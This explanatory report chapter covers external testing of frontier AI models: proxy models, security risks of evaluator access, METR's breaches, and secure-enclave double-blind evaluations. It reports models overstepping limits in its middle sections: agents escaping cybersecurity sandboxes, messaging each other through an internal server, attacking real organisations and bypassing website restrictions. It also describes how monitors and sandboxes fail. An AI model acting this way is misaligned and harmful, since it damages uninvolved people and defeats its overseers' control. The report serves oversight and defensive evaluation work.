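Evaluators can gain time by starting before the final model exists. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the developer will release. The evaluator could then spend several weeks testing the proxy and use the final week to check that the results still applied. UK AISI regarded how to define "similar" and how to validate the results as open scientific questions.

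Comparing scores is the obvious method, but it takes many tests. Suppose both models answer about half the questions correctly. To show with 95% confidence that their true success rates differ by no more than two percentage points, the evaluator would need about 4,800 answers from each model, even if the two scores were identical. That is feasible for short questions but probably not for tasks that take hours.

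Similar average scores also would not show that the models behave alike in rare situations. In peralice's experiment, telling the model it was in a benchmark affected Claude Fable 5.2 far more than the closely related 5.1. An evaluator using 5.1 as a proxy for 5.2 would have missed that difference. Late safety training could cause similar differences between a proxy and the released model, particularly in what they refuse to do.

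A proxy is more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. If an early version can already carry out a serious cyberattack, the finished model probably can too, and the developer has several more weeks to prepare safeguards. If the early version cannot, further training may still add that ability, so the evaluator has to repeat at least the most important tests on the version the developer intends to release.

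## Security during testing

During an outside test, someone may use a tester's access to steal or misuse the model, or the model may attack people who have nothing to do with the test. Theft is the older worry, and attacks by models under test became public in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

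### How access can expose a model

For their May 2026 framework, Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and evaluators. They sorted the dangers of giving outsiders access into seven categories:

- model theft, in which someone obtains a working copy of the model;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one;
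- model manipulation, in which someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor;
- safety bypass, or jailbreaking, in which someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- credential compromise, in which someone steals a tester's password or access key;
- access persistence, in which a tester's access still works after the test has ended.

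The framework also covers six types of access: queries, model internals, configuration (such as the system prompt), training and test data, the tools and connections around the model, and the computers that run it. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means the access helps only indirectly. Their matrix has eight rows because it separates reading a model's internals from altering them, and training data from test results. A dash marks a combination they did not rate.

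| Access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Altering internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
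| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues give theft through ordinary queries a medium rating. An evaluator has to send thousands of prompts and may see raw reasoning that the public cannot. Anyone who took over the evaluator's account could save the replies and train a rival model on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through automated queries. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for watermarking the output, which means hiding a pattern in it that identifies its source. They make both the developer and the evaluator responsible for query limits,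 log reviews and a contract that requires the evaluator to destroy the data afterwards. A low query limit would spoil many tests. Log reviews interfere less, because an honest evaluator's queries should match the agreed tasks.

Manipulation by someone who can alter the model's internals has a high rating. An evaluator with permission to fine-tune a model, or a thief with the evaluator's credentials, could plant a backdoor or remove the model's safeguards. If the developer then released the altered version, the fault would reach every user. The report's table of controls nevertheless has no entry for manipulation. The nearest control is "sandboxed fine-tuning", which the table lists under jailbreaks and assigns to the developer. If evaluators train only a separate copy, and the developer deletes it afterwards, their changes cannot reach the public. The altered copy is still dangerous while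 it exists, so access to it has to end on time.

The ratings are expert judgements of how much each kind of access would help an attacker. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and they do not measure how often attacks happen. Of the incidents that illustrate the categories, only the leak of Meta's LLaMA began with access that a developer had given to researchers. Others involved ordinary customers, a former employee and a contractor. Google, which supported the project, has an interest in protecting its models, but Hurel and colleagues also recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

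### Controls and who applies them

Hurel and colleagues attribute the 2023 LLaMA leak to human error, technical error and inadequate protection. Because Meta had sent out the files, it could not revoke access by closing an account once they leaked. Under structured access, the developer can limit, monitor and end each tester's access.

The basic rule is least privilege, under which each person gets only the permissions their task requires. For example, someone who only grades transcripts does not need access to the model. The developer enforces the rule on its servers, and the evaluator enforces it among its staff.

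The developer should set credentials to expire automatically when a test ends. Both sides then need to check for forgotten accounts, and the evaluator has to report when a staff member leaves. Both also review the logs of each session, which can reveal a stolen key but may also let the developer see the evaluator's questions. This is one reason for interest in secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read.

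Managed devices are computers that an organisation configures, monitors and can wipe remotely. Evaluators are mainly responsible for them, but Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators undergo a security assessment before receiving access.

For the deepest access, a developer can provide a room on its premises with computers that cannot send data out. Evaluators there are much less likely to leak a file by mistake, but they may have to do without their usual tools, and the developer controls when they can work.

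Separation of duties means that no person can complete a risky action alone. A developer might have one employee approve an evaluator's access and another switch it on. Evaluators can similarly separate the staff and systems that handle unreleased models from the rest.

### METR's two near-misses

In August, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks on its systems that year. METR sorts its data into four tiers. The lowest is published material, and the second is keys and unpublished results for public models. The third is keys and results for unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without safeguards. The top tier is confidential information such as release dates and training methods. METR restricts access to the top two tiers.

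In March 2026 a researcher without access to those tiers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the software disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models.

METR was slow to notice, partly because its tests routinely use huge amounts of text and produce odd errors, so heavy use did not stand out. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit.

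In May METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models, and they probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. Around the same time, a bug in its public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible, including some output from sensitive models that METR had put in the database by mistake. METR took the faulty part offline, then restored it a few days later, still unaware of the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any non-public data.

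Least privilege limited the damage in March, because the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could buy. If the researcher had held a key to a model without safeguards, the same mistake could have given a criminal access to it for three weeks. In May the barrier between tiers had already failed, and METR was fortunate that a friendly researcher found the bug. RUSI's matrix has no rating for credentials stolen through the tools around a model, as happened in March.

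METR has since hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner, added alerts for unusual use of keys and moved its public applications to separate infrastructure. A small university group may not be able to afford all this. Strict security conditions could therefore reduce the number of evaluators, unless developers or funders help pay.

### When the model attacks outsiders

Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by models but focus on what people might do with access. Two months after their report came out, the models' behaviour had become the more urgent problem.

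In a cybersecurity test, an AI agent typically has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Testers run its actions in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits the model's access to external systems. Testers often switch off the model's filters, which makes the sandbox much more important. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) likewise concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected its incident as unsafe.

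At OpenAI, isolation failed because the sandboxes shared a service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents without internet access could still install software from an internal server that was connected to the internet. The agents misused this server to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research systems. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after repairs. It discovered the intrusions only after an alert on 19 July.

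Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations from a test environment belonging to the evaluator Irregular. The models did not have to break out of the environment, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left its internet connection open. Neither company had noticed, and according to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which Claude attacked instead. A later, much larger review raised the number of incidents to four, all in Irregular's evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

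The same environment affected two other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. A single mistake by an evaluator can affect every developer that relies on it.

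It was also unclear who should have caught the mistake. Meta's statement attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic said it would approach repairs as if it alone were responsible. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about its own sandboxing, its ability to detect problems as they happen and its rules for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Her letter implies that a developer remains responsible for catching such mistakes when someone else tests its model. That seems right, because the developer decides to switch the safeguards off.

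The UK AISI incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people had a different cause. The institute had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would, but nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

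In October Anthropic further restricted its own testing by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. It did so after Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The measure is blunt, but it does not require anyone to predict which tests will go wrong.

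A test site has to be safe even if the model tries to leave it. Such measures might eventually become less necessary if models behave better, but the evidence so far is mixed. In Anthropic's July review, the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, whereas the oldest carried on. Anthropic acknowledged that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

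### What a test site needs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them itself. Under these practices, the sandbox should by default connect only to the model's API, and the keys should stay outside it, where the model cannot take them. Testers should check this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

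Testers also need to check the tasks themselves. A model that cannot succeed by the intended route may look for another, so Anthropic wants testers to confirm that each task is solvable. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Because people keep registering new web addresses, Irregular plans to check fictional company names against real websites repeatedly.

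Prompts should state which targets and actions are off limits. Anthropic recommends telling the model not to access the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have a connection, whereas a false statement about the environment may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

A sandbox can also leak information to the agent inside it. In an April 2026 experiment, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such information may also help a model recognise a test.

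**Monitoring while the test runs.** Before the incidents, Anthropic usually had automated tools review only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 47% chance of including any of the six in which Claude attacked real organisations. Even a complete review after the tests can only find damage that the model has already done.

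Live monitoring is difficult because the model is supposed to be hacking. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in a test as suspicious. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would produce about 100 false alarms for every real incident.

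Monitors work better if they are given the limits of the exercise, because they then only have to check whether an attack's target is on the permitted list, not judge whether the attack is malicious. Anthropic wants monitors to follow the model's reasoning and actions as well as its network traffic. In its own tests, it has added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

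**Authority to stop.** A warning is useful only if the person who receives it can halt the test. After an alert about unusual data transfers on 28 July, UK AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It disabled access to the models for all users later that day, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI's experience shows that the authority to stop a test must include the authority to prevent a restart. The company had repaired the faults it knew about in early July, but agents were back online by 8 July. Tests should resume only when someone can explain how the model got out and has checked that the route is closed.

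**Prompt notice to those affected.** People may not know that a model has attacked their systems. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI told the company where the attack had come from.

| Test | First sign of trouble | Tester discovers the attacks | Notice to those affected |
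|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | Late May, unauthorised internet access | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, at Irregular | April, earliest incidents | 24 July | From 27 July |
| UK AISI | 25 July, first unsanctioned actions | 28 July | Before its report of 4 August |

Most of the delay at Anthropic came before discovery, so a promise to notify victims quickly would have achieved little without better monitoring. Other developers also need to know, since they may be using the same faulty environment. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance how to share transcripts and other evidence, which can contain a victim's data as well as a developer's secrets.

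### The cost of isolation

Real attackers use the internet, so a test sealed off from it may underestimate what a model could help them do. Irregular argues that some scenarios become unrealistic without controlled internet access. A model might fail only because it could not download a common tool. A sealed environment may also give the model another reason to suspect that it is being tested.

One compromise is to stock the sandbox with the tools an attacker would normally download. OpenAI used an internal software server for this, but it failed because the server was connected to the internet. Testers could avoid that weakness by filling such a server in advance and then disconnecting it. The model would have only the tools the testers had thought of, but it would have no route out through the server.

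UK AISI has already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cybersecurity exercises. These controls can allow some connections and block others, but they need careful design because a site that offers useful tools may also let a model post messages or attack the site's users. The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic's practices allow exceptions for unreleased models if the company and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

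Isolation also takes time. Irregular says its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time beforehand for long attempts to break the sandbox. Developers that want safer tests will have to give evaluators earlier access or accept fewer results. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, but had resumed them by 31 August.

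Many tests, such as question sets, fine-tuning experiments and studies of a model's activations, can usually run without the internet with little loss. Realism and security conflict most in long hacking exercises, where realism matters most and an escape could do the most damage. Evaluators could run these in a sealed environment first. If the model succeeds there, it has shown the ability, and they may not need to connect it to the internet. If it fails, a second run with limited access could show whether isolation was holding it back. The second run would need especially close monitoring, because agents that were stuck on their tasks caused much of the trouble at OpenAI.

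## Testing without either side revealing its secrets

Most security controls protect the developer's model from the evaluator. The evaluator has secrets too, mainly its test questions, and the usual way of testing a closed model reveals them to the developer. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argued that evaluators cannot work effectively unless both sides can keep their secrets, and that most proposals for secure testing had considered only the developer's.

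### What each side needs from the other

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

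Each party needs at least one piece of information that the other wants to keep private. Such information includes files, such as the model's weights, and assurances, for example that the developer has not swapped the model for another version.

The first half of the condition is the familiar dispute over access to a model's internals and training data. The second half, keeping the test questions private, is difficult for a less obvious reason. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed tests and handling the model securely, and the easiest way to check is to look at what the evaluator sends, even though the developer has no real need to read the questions.

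Evaluators object to revealing their tests partly because a developer that knows the questions can prepare a model for them. The scoring method can be worth hiding too. Bucknall and colleagues compare such preparation to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the car ran. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need to detect one. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous or classified details.

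### How test questions leak

When an evaluator uses a developer's API, the developer gets access to the test questions. Encryption protects them on the way to the developer's server, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model. If the developer keeps logs and later trains on them, the questions will be in the next model's training data, even if nobody intended to cheat.

Suppose a safeguard test has 1,000 harmful prompts and a model wrongly answers 10% of them. If 600 of the prompts leak and the next model learns to refuse only those, its failure rate on the test falls to 4%, but it is no safer against a criminal who words a request differently.

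*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites work that found leaks inflate the scores of larger models more.

Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts and replies. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether outside evaluators received this promise or whether anyone could check that a developer kept it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, were wary enough to test OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

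Such promises have since failed elsewhere. The security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake login keys and waited to see whether anyone used the keys. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Dragos concluded that at least three companies hosting models had suffered breaches. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such hosts, removed three of them in November and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) adds that the Chinese developer MiniMax admitted its security system had saved links from prompts and opened them later, including links from requests marked zero-retention.

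None of these cases involved an evaluator's account at a frontier developer, but the MiniMax case shows how a company can break a promise through an automated system that nobody thought to check.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by discarding each question after one use. But new questions are expensive, and scores on different questions are harder to compare. Discarding a classified question also does not help if the developer has already read it. The developer could instead send the evaluator the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

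Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each party only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave is an attempt to do the intermediary's job with a computer.

### What a secure enclave guarantees

Ordinarily, a server's operator can read its memory. The operator could also run a different program from the one a customer requested and return false results. An enclave is meant to prevent both.

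The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

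Attestation lets users check which software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, from the operating system up to the application, the machine computes a hash of that layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report listing these fingerprints. Users can have the report include a random number they have just chosen, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as new.

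A fingerprint is useful only if users know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who builds it gets the same file, and so the same fingerprint. Users compare the fingerprints in the report with the ones they expect and send their data only if they all match. The report also contains a key for an encrypted connection, so the data can go only to the enclave they have checked.

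Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that the operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a user. This guarantee assumes that the hardware and the approved software have no serious flaws.

### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

An enclave protects one user from the computer's operator, but a double-blind evaluation has to protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the difference with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and erases everything. Each would check the attestation report before entering their balance.

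An evaluation using OpenMined's software PySyft follows the same idea:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests the attestation report and checks the fingerprints.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can supply a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
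5. Both parties upload their code and secret files over encrypted connections.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs it only after both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party, or parties, they chose beforehand. It then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

The parties have to consider what the test outputs as carefully as the code it runs. An evaluator who could choose any output could request the model's weights, and a developer who saw every reply could infer many of the test questions. They might therefore agree to release only an overall score, or to encrypt the replies so that only the evaluator can read them.

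Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based AI services, notes that even the file size of a model's weights or serving code can be highly sensitive.

### Approving code without reading all of it

The millionaires can read their whole program, but a developer's code may reveal how its model works, and an evaluator's code may reveal how it grades answers. Each side therefore wants to hide some of its code from the party that has to approve it.

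Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that the code that runs a language model mostly calls functions from public libraries, such as one that multiplies two tables of numbers and another that adds them. The way the developer combines these functions may still be secret.

The developer can therefore black out the sensitive passages of its code. A program called syft-restrict checks that those passages use only functions on an allow-list that both sides accept. The list might include addition and multiplication but nothing that can open a network connection or save a file where someone outside could read it. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code cannot send the questions anywhere, even without knowing what that code calculates. An evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

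The allow-list restricts where data can go, but it does not show that the right calculation was run. A developer could use only permitted functions and still run a more cautious model than the one it sells. Kang's team audited six enclave-based AI systems and found that verification could succeed even when the model was not the one the user had asked for. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model a unique identifier that reveals nothing else about it. The evaluator would still need evidence that the identifier belonged to both the weights in the enclave and those in the public product.

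### The 2024 trial

The non-profit OpenMined first tried the method with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests.

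The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support this kind of protection. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. Participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

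In the trial, the researcher proposing the test could see GPT-2's full architecture. That was harmless for GPT-2, but a developer would probably not accept it for a frontier model. Because both sides used public files, the trial also could not show whether two organisations would trust an enclave with real secrets.

### The evaluation of Gemini

Two years later, Google agreed to put a proprietary model into an enclave. Google's main partner was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose director, Miles Brundage, led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing* and its four levels of assurance. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied questions from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety test. No model had processed these questions, which covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

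The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU, both in their protected modes. Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out a separate test using its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The partners announced the results on 27 August 2026. In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote that contracts and no-logging rules had long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential, and presented encryption as a further safeguard. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the model's responses either.

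| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code that ran the model | Yes | Not all of it | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model's replies | No | Yes | No |
| Findings | Confidential report | Yes | No score published |

AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the replies. According to MINT Research, they then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free API credits from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

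Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's own 2023 measurements of the H100, not from the pilot. They consider the legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than the computing. Both should take less work if organisations can reuse the same contracts and software, but if a developer changes its code for each new model, the code will need at least some new review.

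Google did not risk its most valuable secrets in the pilot. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) shows that the company already had two newer versions by July. Even so, the pilot tested a model with private weights on previously unused questions, which the 2024 trial could not do.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Making full use of the allow-list would have required Google to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, which the team judged too large an engineering task. Some of Google's own code therefore went into the enclave without AVERI being able to inspect it or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but an evaluator with classified questions might not.

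Google also owned the model, operated the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI was therefore trying to hide its questions from the enclave's operator. This weakens the usual argument for an enclave, which is that the operator and the chip's manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against the user.

AVERI could not fully check the operating system either. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy from the source.

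Intel and NVIDIA made the protected hardware, so AVERI did not depend on Google alone to protect the questions. Still, the questions would have been safer on another company's cloud, with an attestation service that Google did not run. The 2024 trial used that kind of arrangement, since neither Anthropic nor UK AISI operated the cloud. Such an arrangement would require Google to send its weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on the enclave to protect them.

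### Larger models and known attacks

An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 H100s before counting working memory. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of protected machines with encrypted connections between them. They have not yet tested this setup.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits* (2025), met the same limit when they built a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves. At the time, protected GPUs could not work together on one model. Using more machines may also create new leaks, because the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model's design even if nobody can read the messages.

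Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets indirectly, for instance from how long an operation takes, while others interfere with the processor or its memory. Once a flaw is known, users can refuse to send data to a machine whose attestation report shows vulnerable software or firmware, but this does not help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Attacks that require physical access are a particular concern when the machine is in the developer's own data centre.

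Recent breaches began with more ordinary mistakes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two commercial services that attackers broke into in November, even though the enclave hardware worked as designed. One company, Phala, had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, NEAR AI, a flaw in the software inside the enclave let an attacker run malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noticed part of this problem in August but missed the steps the attacker later used.

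Both services were open to customers around the clock. An enclave that runs for a few hours and accepts connections only from two known organisations gives attackers less opportunity. But open code and valid attestation did not prevent the NEAR AI breach, and most evaluators would have less time to review the code than those volunteers had.

### Tests that need human judgement

AVERI's staff graded the replies after the run, so a double-blind test can include human judgement at the end. Human judgement is harder to include during the run, when a person has to decide what to do next. For example, a safeguard tester reads a refusal, thinks of another approach and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times.

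An enclave could relay such a conversation if both parties approved code for it. The developer would then be unable to see whether the tester was staying within the agreed limits, which Bucknall and colleagues say it needs to know. The parties could put an automated monitor inside the enclave, but they would have to agree on its rules, which might reveal the tester's plans.

Experiments on a model's internals raise a similar difficulty because each new experiment may need new code. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on one small computation took nearly half an hour. Broad advance approval would save time but give the evaluator more chances to extract information about the model. Both pilots avoided these problems by running fixed sets of prompts.

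Hacking exercises are also poorly suited to enclaves, because their practice networks and tools would have to be inside the enclave or safely connected to it. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could still make such tests more secure, because if a model tampered with its sandbox, the software's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. However, the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so catching a later change would require further checks during the test.

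Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to notice. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who said, after METR tested one of the company's models, that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can offer much of this help by giving evaluators more information about the model. They accept that evaluators will sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows, but think the evaluators' independence may justify this.

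The public has even less information. Readers of the Gemini reports cannot tell whether the questions were good, whether AVERI graded the answers fairly or how well the model did. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could assess evaluators, and that tests without sensitive content could be more open. An evaluator could also publish its scores while keeping the questions secret.

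### Zero-knowledge proofs and encrypted computation

Cryptography offers ways to avoid relying on a chip manufacturer. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. A developer would first publish a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. With each answer, it would supply a proof that those weights produced that answer to the evaluator's question. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights, and a developer that had substituted another model could not produce a valid proof.

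This would give evaluators better evidence about which model they had tested than the Gemini pilot did. But it does not hide the questions from the developer, who has to process them to produce the answers and proofs. Bucknall and colleagues examined two 2024 proposals for audits based on zero-knowledge proofs and found that both assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

The other obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, because the developer has to prove the huge number of calculations behind every token. The computing needed also rises with the size of the model and the length of its answers. Running the model in an enclave takes a few per cent more computing than an ordinary run.

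Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, would hide the evaluator's questions from the developer. The evaluator would send encrypted questions to the developer, whose model would produce encrypted answers that only the evaluator could read. The weights would stay with the developer. This method alone does not prove which model produced the answers.

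| Method | Weights hidden from evaluator | Questions hidden from developer | Evidence of what ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary API | Yes | No | None |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Attestation, if users can check the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Mathematical proof |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | None by itself |

Until recently, homomorphic encryption was far too slow for language models. On 30 November, De Poorter (2026) announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the company Belfort had run Llama 3.1 8B this way at two tokens per second, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 42 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same test on a trillion-weight model would take about seven months on the same equipment.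 Evaluators could use the method for a short test of a small model, but it is far too slow for a frontier model with a week until release.

For now, improving enclave software is probably the more useful line of research. Kang's team and its collaborators have produced computer-checked proofs of how such software behaves. One proves that a small program for running models with the design of Llama 2 7B cannot create or change files and can send its output only through one designated channel, whatever weights the developer loads. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it does not have to be repeated for every answer. A similar proof for Google's software could have reassured AVERI about the code it could not inspect, but software that runs a frontier model across many processors is much larger and harder to verify.

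Developers may have commercial reasons to do some of this work. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which uses the same kind of hardware to hide customers' prompts from the company running the model. If developers adapt their main models to run in enclaves for paying customers, evaluators will need to ask for less special engineering.

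## Evaluators working inside the developer

Evaluators usually test a model close to release, even when a secure enclave protects both sides' secrets during the test. Some risks arise earlier or depend on how the developer uses the model in its own work. In 2026 a few evaluators began to examine these risks from inside developers' offices.

### What tests of a finished model miss

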